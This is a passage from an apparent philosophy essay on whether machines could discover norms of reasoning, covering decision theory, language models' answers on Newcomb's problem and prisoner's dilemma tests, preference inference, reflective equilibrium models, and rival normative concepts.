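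Richard Ngo, who is sympathetic to FDT, describes it in *Science-informed normativity* as "still a very incomplete theory", though it made him more hopeful that ideas about rationality will converge. One difficulty is that FDT relies on what would follow if a function gave a different output from the one it actually gives. It is hard to say, for example, what the world would be like if 7 × 8 were 54. Supporters of FDT argue that both older theories miss something, and so do some other researchers. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), agents that follow either of the older theories fail to capture the causal structure of Newcomb's problem.

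Critics mostly object to how supporters argue for FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in that problem. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, whom Garfinkel quotes, replies that it isn't clear what "depends" means here. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem is unfair, because what you win also depends on what is in the opaque box, which you can't control. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. MacAskill adds that defenders of CDT think two-boxing has the higher expected utility, so anyone who says that FDT gets more utility in Newcomb's problem is assuming that they are wrong.

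FDT could still be true, but these objections show that its supporters cannot establish it by counting winnings, since they first have to persuade everyone else to count the same way. The story of the driver is persuasive because nobody wants to die in the desert, but a causal decision theorist can again say that paying was a mistake, even though it was worth being someone who pays.

### What language models say

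Since results do not settle the question, people might ask what capable AI systems think about it. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and others released a dataset of questions about problems like Newcomb's. Some questions test competence, such as what EDT or CDT recommends in a given case, and supporters of both theories agree on the answers. Others ask about attitudes, such as what the model itself would do. Models that did better on the competence questions tended to give answers more favourable to EDT on the attitude questions.

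The same relation has appeared in much newer models. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report that it found the trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic got a similar result when it repeated the evaluation on Claude Fable 5, and its *System Card* (2026) has a section on decision theory. The dataset's creators have since calculated that the correlation between competence and rejecting CDT's answers is 0.97 among Anthropic's models, about 0.55 among OpenAI's, and about 0.8 among all the models they tested.

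One could treat this as evidence against CDT, much as Shulman proposes trusting whichever AIs do best on questions that people can check. If understanding a dispute better makes a reasoner more likely to take one side, that is some reason to think that side is right. However, humans who understand the arguments thoroughly still disagree. And among Anthropic's flagship models, rejecting CDT correlates as strongly with a later release date as with competence, so other changes between models could explain the trend.

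An obvious candidate is the text the models learned from. Supporters of one-boxing and of FDT have written a great deal online, especially on the forum LessWrong, and newer models may have learned more of it, or learned it better. Companies that train their models on Claude's answers would also pass on its opinions. In one informal test, Fable took both boxes when asked in the usual way, but only one when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about its own position. What the model had read about other people's opinions seems to have influenced at least one of these answers.

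It is also unclear which theory the models favour. EDT and FDT agree about nearly all the questions in the dataset, so a high EDT score could equally reflect a preference for FDT. When asked directly, models typically say they prefer FDT or something close to it.

Kundu and colleagues had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Without a similarity score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, defected when told 0% and always cooperated when told 100%. These six began to cooperate every time somewhere between 60% and 80%.

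An evidential reasoner would behave much like this. With the payoffs given earlier, suppose the other player does the same as you with probability s and the opposite otherwise. Cooperating is worth 3s and defecting is worth s + 5(1 − s), so cooperating is better once s is above about 71%. The models more often assumed that a player who was not following their lead would defect. In that case, cooperating is worth 3s but defecting is worth only 1, so cooperating is better once s is above a third.

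The models' written reasoning suggests that they were not being generous. All of them gave weight to their own payoff, and few mentioned the good of both players. The argument that similar players will choose alike became more common as the score rose. But GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, even 100%. It tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it could not affect, as a causal decision theorist would.

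Other results are harder to explain as the careful application of any theory. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time when the score was 80%, but never when it was higher. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable, which is very little evidence about what the other player will do. Kundu and colleagues took ten samples of each decision, so the percentages are rough, but the effects are large.

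Developers could test whether models would come to favour one-boxing on their own by training several of them on text that explained probability and causation but left out every discussion of Newcomb's problem and similar problems. If those models learned to one-box as they became more capable, and could explain why, their agreement could not be dismissed as repetition of what others had written about the problem. A causal decision theorist could still say that they had all made the same tempting mistake, as many people do with the gambler's fallacy. But most people who commit the gambler's fallacy give it up when someone explains it to them, so it would matter whether the models switched to two-boxing after reading the case for it.

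Researchers would also have to word the question carefully. Neal limits the standard problem to human participants, but developers can run a copy of a language model on the same question in advance. A model that cannot rule out being the copy has the same reason to one-box as Neal's simulated person, and CDT supports that reason. To find out whether a model rejects CDT, researchers should ask it what a human ought to do when the predictor has only statistics about people.

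## Learning the norms from human judgement

Language models may have learned their answers to Newcomb's problem from people's writing. A machine could also study people deliberately to learn how one ought to reason. It might begin with what people do, since behaviour is easy to record and most people reason well enough to manage everyday life.

### Why behaviour is not enough

Suppose a gambler sees a fair coin land heads five times and then bets $10 on tails. He may want money and think tails is due, in which case he has reasoned badly. Or he may know the odds and just enjoy backing tails after a run of heads. The bet is the same either way, so a machine can't infer from it whether he made a mistake.

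Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that more observation would not help. They model a person as two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives a number for how much the person wants each act in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, so it contains all of the person's good reasoning and all of their biases. The machine has to work out both parts from behaviour alone, even though the proof assumes it already knows what the person would do in every situation.

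Suppose the gambler's rewards are those in the top row of this table. The bottom row has the same numbers with their signs reversed.

| | Bet on tails | Keep the $10 | Bet on heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −R | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Someone who perfectly maximises R bets on tails, because 1 is the highest number in the top row. Someone who perfectly minimises −R also bets on tails, because −1 is the lowest number in the bottom row. The two act alike in every other situation too, although the first always gets what he most wants and the second what he least wants. A machine that mistook one for the other and tried to help him would do as much harm as possible.

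Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because the person's planner might ignore the reward function and produce that behaviour regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a machine does to help the person, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

Choosing the simplest theory, as scientists often do when several fit the same data, does not work here. Solomonoff measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program, and by that measure the maximiser and the minimiser are about equally simple. A program that describes one needs only a short addition to reverse the signs and describe the other.

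Some absurd descriptions may even be simpler than the sensible one. One is that the gambler is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what he does in every situation. This takes hardly more space to write down than his behaviour does. A sensible description would also have to specify his biases, which can be very particular. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of their argument as a conjecture. They also admit that someone could invent a programming language in which the sensible description was the shortest, but the inventor would need to know it first.

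"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) compares its result to Hume's point that an "ought" can't be derived from an "is". To infer people's preferences from their behaviour, a machine needs what the paper calls normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Observation can't supply these assumptions. People must share some of them, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

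It might be enough for the machine to make a modest assumption, that people usually mean remarks such as the gambler's later admission that he was silly to think tails was due. Without that assumption, his remark is only more behaviour, and a perfect minimiser of −R would say it too. So a machine could learn a great deal about reasoning by watching people, but it could not get its first norm that way, because it needs at least one norm to distinguish people's mistakes from their wishes.

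If the machine asks people which decisions are rational, it will get conflicting answers. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which many people break the independence axiom, as the coin-tossing animals seemed to do. The participants disagreed about what was rational, and some changed their minds after reading an argument for one of the answers.

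### Reflective equilibrium

In the same book as his puzzle about "grue", Nelson Goodman described a way to resolve such conflicts. In his view, we justify an inference by showing that it follows a good rule, and we justify a rule by showing that it fits the inferences we accept. When the two conflict, we change whichever we are more willing to give up. Suppose a student believes that nobody should draw a conclusion from a single case, but she concluded that hot stoves burn after burning her hand once. She will probably keep the conclusion and make an exception to the rule. Goodman thought that once rules and inferences agree, neither needs further justification.

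John Rawls later called this agreement reflective equilibrium and used the method to defend principles of justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that the judgements people start with can be about particular cases or as general as the principles. They count as judgements because somebody actually holds them, whereas principles are proposed as ways to represent that person's outlook.

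Goodman gave no advice about what to do when someone can give up neither the rule nor the inference. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, fill this gap with a formal model that a computer can run. The model starts with a fixed list of sentences and the logical relations between them. A person accepts some of the sentences, rejects others and may have no view on the rest. A theory is a consistent set of sentences, called principles, together with everything that follows from them. Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, determine how good a combination of judgements and theory is:

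- **Account** is how well the theory fits the person's current judgements. Add 1 for each judgement that the theory contradicts or does not imply, and 0.3 for each sentence that the theory settles but the person has no view on. Divide the total by the number of sentences on the list, square the result and subtract it from 1.
- **Systematicity** is how much the theory gets out of its principles. Subtract 1 from the number of principles, divide by the number of sentences the theory settles, square the result and subtract it from 1.
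- **Faithfulness** is how much the person has kept of her original judgements. Count those she has reversed or dropped, divide by the number of sentences on the list, square the result and subtract it from 1.

In the main examples, the overall score is 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.1 × faithfulness. The computer finds the theory with the best score for the person's judgements, then the judgements with the best score for that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. The process always ends, because every change raises the score and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and judgements.

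### A bad rule with a nearly perfect score

Beisbart and colleagues use bare symbols in their examples. Here is one of them with sentences about chance in place of the symbols:

1. Nothing that happens beforehand affects the chances of a fair coin, die or roulette wheel.
2. The longer something goes without happening, the more likely it becomes.
3. Blowing on a fair die before throwing it makes no difference to the chances.
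4. After five heads, a fair coin is still as likely to land heads as tails.
5. A fair die that has not shown a six for ten throws is no less likely than usual to show one.
6. A number that has not come up on a fair roulette wheel for 100 spins is more likely than usual to come up next.
7. The longer you have waited for a lift, the more likely it is to come in the next few seconds.

Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6. Sentence 2, the gambler's rule, implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. Suppose Ann accepts sentences 3 to 7 and has never thought about the two general rules. Four of her five judgements are sensible, but she is wrong about the roulette wheel. One possible run goes as follows.

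| Step | Change | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopt a theory with 2 and 3 as its principles | 0.948 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| 2 | Make the judgements match the theory | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| 3 | Remove 3 from the theory | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.991 |
| 4 | Stop judging that 3 is true | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.918 | 0.992 |

The first theory contradicts Ann's judgement about the coin, which adds 1 to the count. It also settles the two general rules, which adds 0.3 each. The total is 1.6 out of 7, so account is 1 − (1.6/7)², or 0.948. The gambler's rule alone would have scored only 0.952 overall at this stage, because it leaves her judgement about blowing on dice unexplained. At the second step she gives up her correct judgement about the coin. By the third, everything else fits so well that a simpler theory scores higher even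 though it leaves one judgement unexplained, and at the last step she drops that judgement too.

Ann ends up with the gambler's rule as her only principle, and her judgements match it exactly. She could have ended up with sentence 1 instead, by changing her mind about roulette and dropping her view about lifts. That outcome has the same score, and the computer chooses between the two paths at random.

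The weights also affect where she stops. The last step raises account by 1/49 and lowers faithfulness by 3/49, so it is worth taking only if account has more than three times the weight of faithfulness. Beisbart and colleagues suggest several ways to choose the weights, including leaving the choice to the person, but acknowledge that the method would then give less specific advice and might seem arbitrary.

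They ran the process from 500 random starting points with these weights and this list of sentences. It reached the highest possible score in 95% of runs, and in 75% of those the judgements and theory matched exactly. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88% and 65%. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested four versions of the model more widely. They drew no general conclusion about how well the model performs, because the results depended so much on the weights and the number of sentences.

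Different people may reach different reflective equilibria. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a model in which every individual is sure to reach an equilibrium, but found it surprisingly difficult to get a community to settle on a small number of equilibria. A machine that used this method to learn from people might therefore find many sets of norms and no reason to prefer any one of them.

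In real life, Ann would probably be surer about the coin than about the roulette wheel. Beisbart and colleagues left such differences out to keep the model simple, but say these would be easy to add. If her judgement about the coin counted for more, she would be more likely to end up with the right rule, but giving surer judgements more weight helps only if people are surest about what they have got right.

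### Stich's objection

Some people really do seem to be in Ann's position. Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, argue that many gamblers follow the gambler's rule and would happily endorse it if someone put it to them. At least one author of a logic textbook did. Henry Coppée wrote in *Elements of Logic* that if one face of a die has failed to appear in very many throws, its chances get "stronger and stronger". (When the book first came out, he held the same professorship at the University of Pennsylvania that Goodman held when he published his account of justification.)

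Their other examples include a mistake about medicine. Suppose 581 of 664 people who had a treatment recovered, as did 287 of 328 who didn't. The recovery rate is 87.5% in both groups, so the figures are no evidence that the treatment works. In experiments, many people concluded from figures like these that the treatment worked, often because so many of those treated had recovered. They were also willing to endorse the rule behind this conclusion. On Goodman's account, both the rule and the conclusion would be justified, which seems wrong.

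A defender of Goodman can reply that these people are not in a stable equilibrium, because a teacher could show them that the rule conflicts with other things they believe. But people can also learn bad rules from persuasive teachers, and Coppée's readers presumably learned one from him. The defender therefore needs to distinguish instruction from mere persuasion without assuming that we already know which rules are right.

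*Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity* (Stich 1988) presents a version of the objection that no longer depends on experimental results. Stich distinguishes two claims a supporter of reflective equilibrium could make: that passing the test is good evidence that a rule is justified, and that being justified just is passing the test. He attacks the second claim by pointing out that the gambler's rule could pass the test for some possible group of people. We would not say that they were justified in using it, so passing the test can't be all there is to being justified.

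This doesn't refute the first claim, since good evidence can sometimes mislead. The distinction affects what a machine could discover. If being justified just is passing the test, a machine could discover which rules are justified by correctly predicting where people's reflection would end. If passing the test is only evidence of justification, the machine would also need some reason to think that people's reflection leads in the right direction.

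Stich considers several ways to repair the stronger claim. One is to insist that the gambler's rule is justified for people who would accept it on reflection, but he has only heard this in conversation and doesn't take it seriously. A more popular repair is wide reflective equilibrium, in which a person's rules must also fit their views on subjects such as psychology, language and knowledge. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares this process with the ways developers adjust language models, including red teaming, where testers try to provoke bad answers.

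Wide equilibrium would help Ann if her other views included probability theory, because it would rule out sentence 2 from the start. It would be less help to someone who thought that fate evens things out. Stich and Nisbett once favoured another repair, which is to count only the equilibrium of people we regard as experts. Most statisticians would reject the gambler's rule. But readers in 1874 might well have regarded the author of a logic textbook as an expert, and a machine that learned from experts would have to decide which ones to trust.

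Stich thinks both repairs have the "dubious virtue" of making counterexamples hard to find, since it is so difficult to show that anything is in wide equilibrium for anyone. It would also be hard for a machine to check its prediction of where a person's reflection would end, because hardly anybody completes the process.

### Do coherence norms apply to language models?

A language model could run something like this process on its own answers, changing them until they fit together. Whether it would be doing anything rational depends on whether it has beliefs. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't is irrational. A toaster is arational because norms of rationality don't apply to it.

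Hofweber and colleagues argue that coherence norms apply to some language models and not to others. They start from the idea that a belief has gone wrong if it is false. If you imagine that you are the head chef of a French restaurant, it doesn't matter that you aren't, but if you believe it, you have made a mistake. Developers first train a language model to predict how a text will continue. A part of the model that represents the world fulfills its function if it improves those predictions, even if what it represents is false. They conclude that a model with only this training may have no beliefs. If developers then train it to give truthful answers, some of its internal states may acquire the function of being true, and coherence norms can apply to them.

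They propose measuring how strongly such a model believes something by the probabilities it gives to possible next words. One could then check whether its confidence obeys the laws of probability. A model that was 70% confident that a treatment works and 50% confident that it doesn't would be incoherent, because the two figures should add up to 100%.

The argument about training is weaker than it looks, because developers often rely on people to judge whether an answer is truthful. If the raters commit the gambler's fallacy, the training will reward answers that commit it too. Arguably, the function of the model's states is then to match what raters believe rather than to be true. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that the raters are at least trying to reward truth, much as a teacher with some false opinions is still trying to teach the facts.

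Existing models' answers do not always seem consistent with one another. For example, GPT-6 Sol treated an argument's source unevenly in Loi's tests, and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to cooperate with the players most similar to it in the prisoner's dilemma.

Coherence is only part of what a machine would need to discover about reasoning. Ann made her judgements perfectly coherent by adopting the gambler's rule.

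### Do norms of reasoning form a system?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that models can overcome gaps and errors in their training data because "all the true things are connected in the world", while lies tend not to fit. Queloz, who doubts that truths about values are connected in this way, illustrates the idea with a noughts-and-crosses grid that contains a single cross, in the middle row of the left-hand column. Someone who knows that the cross is not in the top row, the bottom row, the middle column or the middle row of the right-hand column can work out, without being told, that it is not elsewhere in the right-hand column.

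The connections can also expose errors. Several witnesses to a crime may agree on a false story, but a detective who keeps investigating will probably find a fact that contradicts it, and he can then reconsider everything they told him. Queloz thinks current models make only limited use of such connections but could in principle use them much more. He argues that the less a model can rely on them in a subject, the less people should rely on the model to make decisions for them.

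Norms of reasoning seem to be a better subject than values, at least where they involve probability. Suppose a model's training data included Coppée's passage but no criticism of it. The data would probably still include the claim that all 64 possible sequences of six tosses of a fair coin are equally likely. Only two begin with five heads, and one of those ends in tails, so the chance of tails after five heads is one half. The model could work out from this that the gambler's rule is wrong about coins. If it also accepted that people's expectations should match the chances, it could conclude that they ought not to expect tails, even if nobody had written that down.

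This would be a small discovery of a norm, but it depends on two premises that the model got from people. A gambler who thinks that coins have memories would deny that the 64 sequences are equally likely, yet his opinions might still obey every law of probability. Those laws constrain how a person's degrees of confidence fit together, but they allow many different priors. A model that started with the gambler's prior could apply the same laws and wrongly revise true statements in its data.

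Some norms of reasoning also conflict, much as values do. People who want to believe as many truths as possible should form beliefs quickly, but doing so makes it harder to avoid error. Simplicity can also conflict with fit, since the simplest theory may not be the one that fits the data most closely. Beisbart and colleagues had to assign numerical weights to simplicity and fit before their computer could start, and the laws of probability don't determine those weights. Queloz's worry therefore applies to norms of reasoning too, though less to deduction and probability than to judgements about when the evidence is good enough.

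Queloz suggests that when two sets of claims are equally coherent, a model could favour the one that agrees with sources its developers have marked as authoritative. This would settle Ann's choice between the two rules correctly if the source were a good modern textbook, but wrongly if it were Coppée's.

### Philosophers who grade machines

Philosophers are one possible authority on these norms. In a plan that Bentham's Bulldog calls the escalating ladder, philosophers would grade the first generation of AIs, and each generation would then grade the next. The plan depends on graders being able to recognise philosophy better than their own. As an example, he says it is easier to tell that Derek Parfit's work is very good than to match it.

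The graders would judge how well an AI argued and would try not to reward it for agreeing with them, except that they could treat a sufficiently absurd conclusion, such as that the Earth is flat, as evidence that the argument went wrong. This exception seems sensible, but it lets the graders' opinions affect their grades. A grader who accepted the gambler's rule would probably think that an AI had gone wrong if it denied that tails was due.

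Bentham's Bulldog would also look for agreement, this time among AIs from several separate ladders. He considers that they might never agree, because an ideal follower of Kant might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than an ideal utilitarian. He thinks this is far from obvious, given how much philosophy he believes people already know. Unlike Shulman's contest, his plan does not require questions with answers that people can check, but without such answers nobody would notice if the grading slowly got worse.

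A small error rate could matter over many generations. Suppose there is a 5% chance at each step that the graders reward a persuasive mistake, and that later graders inherit the mistake without correcting it. The chance of getting through ten steps without such a mistake is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Bentham's Bulldog would presumably expect better graders to correct some of their teachers' mistakes. Graders are more likely to correct a mistake that conflicts with their other beliefs, such as Coppée's mistake about the coin, than a bad prior or a bad choice of weights.

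### Can it be rational to be wrong about rationality?

In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum argues that mistakes about the requirements of rationality are themselves mistakes of rationality, a claim he calls the Fixed Point Thesis. People can rationally hold false beliefs about other matters when their evidence is misleading. For instance, a detective who believes several apparently honest witnesses may be wrong about the crime without having reasoned badly. If Titelbaum is right, a machine that inherited a mistake about rationality from its graders would not have this excuse.

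He restricts the thesis to truths that people can know without relying on experience. If Frank writes a requirement of rationality on a napkin and you misread his handwriting, you may have a false belief about what is on the napkin without being irrational. The thesis also concerns only false beliefs, so nobody has to have an opinion about every requirement.

Titelbaum starts from a premise most philosophers accept, that it is irrational to hold a belief while believing that rationality forbids it. Suppose rationality requires Ben to think that heads and tails are equally likely, but a respected textbook has convinced him that rationality forbids this. If he thinks so anyway, he is doing what he believes is irrational, and if he doesn't, he is breaking the requirement. Either way his state of mind is rationally flawed, and he can fix it only by giving up his false belief about what rationality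 forbids. The textbook therefore can't have made that belief rational.

It may seem odd that rationality should require people to be right about one subject and not about others. The philosopher Daniel Garber made a similar complaint about logic and mathematics. He thought not knowing the smallest prime number above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many books are in the Library of Congress. Titelbaum replies that a theory of rationality can't drop all its requirements about logical truths without losing requirements that we want to keep. If the theory allows someone to be only 90% confident that Socrates is mortal if all humans are, it also allows her to be 80% confident that all humans are mortal but only 70% confident that Socrates is.

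Garber's prime number is hard to find, and some requirements of rationality may be just as hard to work out. Titelbaum allows that rationality might require people to avoid only mistakes that are obvious enough or within their reach. A requirement that is obscure to a student might be within reach of a system that can check thousands of arguments, so this restriction would excuse fewer mistakes in a more capable machine.

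The thesis is still hard to accept in Ben's case. A student in 1874 who trusted his logic professor about dice was doing what students usually ought to do. Titelbaum would answer that he evaluates states of mind, not the people who have them, and that he doesn't assign praise or blame. So his thesis implies that a machine misled by its teachers has a rational flaw, but not that anyone should blame it. One could also reject the premise and say that someone with misleading evidence about rationality may sometimes reasonably believe what he thinks he shouldn't.

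If Titelbaum is right, human judgement can't make it rational for a machine to accept a false norm, however many people agree on it. His thesis also implies that when two equally well-informed and rational people discover that they have assessed the same evidence differently, whoever assessed it correctly should stand firm, though most philosophers think both should move towards the other's view. On his view, an AI on the escalating ladder that had worked out the right norm should keep it even if all its graders disagreed. But the graders would give it a low mark, and the developers would build the next generation from its rivals.

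## Two machines with rival standards of reason

Titelbaum assumes that there is a correct norm for a machine to work out. But two machines might follow different norms without either being wrong about any fact.

Suppose machines A and B know everything about the world so far, including all of logic and mathematics, the record of every method of reasoning, and the exact chance of every future event. They are unsure only about how chance events will turn out. Machine A believes what it ought to believe, while B believes what it ought* (read "ought-star") to believe. Ought* guides B's thinking just as ought guides A's, but the two standards sometimes support different beliefs.

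For example, suppose one ought to believe a claim once it is at least 90% probable, but one ought* to believe it only once it is at least 99% probable. A drug has a 95% chance of curing the next patient, and both machines are 95% confident that it will. A therefore believes the drug will cure her and starts planning her discharge. B suspends judgement and asks the doctor to keep a second treatment ready.

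Watching more patients would not show which machine has the better standard. With 1,000 patients like her, A would on average form 950 true beliefs and 50 false ones, while B would form none. Whether this counts in A's favour depends on how bad it is to believe something false. If a true belief scores 1, a false one scores −L, and suspending judgement scores 0, then believing a claim with probability p has an expected score of p − L(1 − p), which is above zero when p is above L/(1 + L). This threshold is 90% if L is 9, and 99% if L is 99.

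| | True beliefs | False beliefs | Score if L is 9 | Score if L is 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 950 | 50 | 500 | −4,000 |
| Machine B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each machine does better under the scoring that fits its own threshold, and they agree about every number in the table. They could avoid this conflict by giving up belief and reporting only probabilities. But reasoners who did not know the chances could disagree in the same way about which prior to start with.

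### Eklund's rival concepts

The philosopher Matti Eklund wrote *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) about rival standards like these. In his sense, two concepts are rivals if they have the same normative role but pick out different things. In *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, McPherson explains a concept's normative role as roughly the part it plays in deliberation and in criticising other people. When A concludes that it ought to believe something, it normally believes it and criticises machines that don't. B does the same when it concludes that it ought* to believe something.

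If A tells B that it ought to lower its threshold, B can agree and add that A ought* to raise its own. If A says there are good reasons to go by ought, B can reply that there are good reasons* to go by ought*. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, calls this an "alarming symmetry", a phrase borrowed from McPherson. The two machines track different truths equally well.

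A realist can accept this symmetry and hold that there are independent truths about both ought and ought*. The symmetry is a problem for what Eklund calls ardent realists, who think that reality itself favours some ways of acting or thinking over others. Many people who hope that a machine could discover how to reason are probably hoping for something like this. Eklund says he may himself regard the further question of which standard reality favours as an illusion.

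Ardent realists could deny that the case is possible. They could suggest that any concept that plays the role of ought in someone's thinking refers to what ought refers to. A and B would then be disagreeing about a single question, as two doctors might disagree about whether a drug is safe, and at least one machine would be missing a fact. This is a natural way to describe two machines that criticise each other's beliefs. But it is mysterious how a concept's role in guiding thought could fix what it refers to, and several prominent theories say that other things, such as what causes people to use the word, help to fix it. Eklund adds that the problem might return even if this reply worked, because B could have a whole system of concepts whose roles differed slightly from those of A's. The question would then be which system to use.

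The size of the problem also depends on how much the standards conflict. If B's threshold were 90.01%, hardly anyone would care which machine was right.

### Why no fact would settle it

Clarke-Doane argues in *Epistemic Non-Factualism and Methodology* that facts could never settle which standard to follow. He starts from William Alston's suggestion that some disputes about knowledge and justification might be merely verbal. Observers moving relative to each other can disagree about whether two flashes of light were simultaneous. Physicists say that the flashes are simultaneous relative to one frame of reference and not to another, which leaves nothing to argue about. We could likewise say that A's belief about the drug meets one standard of justification and not another, but the doctor would still have to decide whether to believe that the drug will work.

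The rest of the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People want to know what they ought to believe so that they can decide what to believe. Clarke-Doane calls this a question of intellectual policy.
2. For any standard of belief that people use, someone can define another that sometimes conflicts with it.
3. Each standard endorses itself. One ought to follow ought, and one ought* to follow ought*.
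4. So the fact that one ought to follow ought does not help anyone choose between the two.
5. No other fact helps either, because someone can always accept the fact and still wonder what to do about it.
6. So questions of intellectual policy are not questions of fact.

Step 5 extends an argument that G. E. Moore published in 1903. Moore pointed out that someone can believe an act has any given descriptive property, such as maximising pleasure, without judging it to be good. Clarke-Doane thinks someone can also judge that the act is good and still ask whether to do it, because there are other properties similar to goodness that she could pursue instead.

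A and B would still face a choice if they appealed to a more general ought. If someone will kill your friend unless you believe that the number of stars is even, presumably you ought to believe it, all things considered, though the evidence gives you no reason to. A and B could ask which threshold they ought to use in this sense, but there is also an all-things-considered ought*, and they would have to choose between the two oughts.

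Step 3 eliminates some standards. Someone who follows the rule "believe only what an experiment has confirmed" cannot believe the rule is right, because no experiment has confirmed it. A machine could find failures of this kind by itself, which would be a modest discovery about norms. But many standards pass the test, including both thresholds.

Another possibility is that one of the concepts is privileged because it marks a real division in nature, as "gold" seems to and "bought on a Tuesday" does not. Perhaps ought is more like "gold" than ought* is. The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta doubts that any such privilege could give a norm its authority. In "Normative Non-Naturalism and the Problem of Authority" (2017), he asks why the mere existence of a special property should guide anyone's conduct, and argues that calling the property "goodness" does not answer the question. Clarke-Doane makes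 a similar point with a dilemma. If being privileged is a plain descriptive fact, then learning that ought is privileged is irrelevant to policy. If it is an evaluative fact, then there may be a rival evaluative concept, privileged*, that applies to ought* instead. Scientists have good reason to prefer concepts like "gold" because such concepts allow better predictions, but A and B already predict equally well.

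If Clarke-Doane is right, anyone who tries to settle intellectual policy by finding facts is using the wrong kind of method, however reliable it is. His examples are Quine's naturalism, Timothy Williamson's practice of choosing the theory that explains most, and the analysis of concepts. Suppose analysis shows that knowledge requires some connection between a belief and the fact it is about, and that our mathematical beliefs lack this connection even though they could not easily have been false. Clarke-Doane thinks we should not give up mathematics for that reason. We could aim instead for knowledge*, which is like knowledge but does not require the connection. Someone who wants true beliefs has no reason to give one up just because it lacks this connection.

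He thinks people settle policy questions by practical reasoning, as non-cognitivists have long said, and he does not conclude that every policy is acceptable. The doctor can consider what will happen if she is wrong about the drug and then decide. A machine that knew every fact could also decide, but it would not have discovered that its decision was true.

Practical reasoning may face the same difficulty. People do it well or badly, so someone could presumably define a rival standard for it too. Eklund considers whether what to do and what to do* are different questions. Clarke-Doane could answer that B doesn't need another concept to decide, because deciding is something one does, not a further belief. But then it is hard to explain what would be wrong with a machine that decided to believe whatever was amusing, like Ben, who believes there is intelligent life on the moon.

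McPherson and Plunkett (2022), in *Normative standards and the epistemology of conceptual ethics*, argue that there is no general reason to expect choosing a standard to be easier than discovering the true one, even though people can design concepts to suit their purposes. Asking which concepts we should use is itself a normative inquiry, so it has the same difficulties as other normative inquiries. Developers who wanted to give a machine the best threshold would first need to know what makes one threshold better than another.

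### Does one standard have real authority?

Some philosophers will say it is confused to ask why one should do what one ought to do. Anyone can sensibly ask why they should follow etiquette. But if an act is both impolite and obligatory, then according to *Explaining Practical Normativity*, someone who fails to do it has made a mistake, and not merely a mistake relative to some standard. Settling such conflicts is part of what the practical ought is for. On this view, a doctor who agrees that she ought to believe the drug will work, and then asks whether to believe it, is asking a question she has already answered.

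This seems right as a description of how people use the word. But B uses ought* to close questions too. It can say that A has made a mistake*, not merely a mistake* relative to some standard. Anyone who says that only A's concept has real authority has to explain what real authority is, and Eklund doubts that anyone can do so without relying on one of the disputed concepts.

### Norms that come with believing

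Constitutivists look for an answer in the nature of belief. Hanson (2025), in *How to Be an Epistemic Constitutivist (Without Being a Moral Constitutivist)*, compares norms of belief to those of chess. To play chess is, in part, to be subject to certain norms, such as that you should not miss a chance to checkmate your opponent. If you should move your queen, but a phone call takes you away and you never return to the game, you haven't played badly, because the norm applied only while you were playing. You can't get around a norm against moving your knight in the same way, because if you are moving your knight, you are still playing.

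Hanson finds the same pattern in norms of belief. In an example she takes from Adam Leite, you are standing by a door at a convention centre, and everyone who comes out has a dog, which is excellent evidence that the next person will have one too. If you aren't interested and never consider the question, you do nothing wrong by failing to form that belief. If you are curious, look at the evidence and still don't form it, you have gone wrong. But anyone who believes a contradiction goes wrong, however little they care about the subject. Hanson thinks the best explanation is that norms of belief govern the activity of considering a question, and apply to people only while they are doing it.

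In 2006 David Enoch raised a well-known objection to constitutivists who try to derive morality from what it is to be an agent. He imagined a "shmagent", which is as similar to an agent as possible but lacks the feature that is supposed to give rise to the norms, and is perfectly happy without it. B could say something similar. It might have no beliefs, only beliefs*, which guide what it says and does but are governed by ought* rather than ought.

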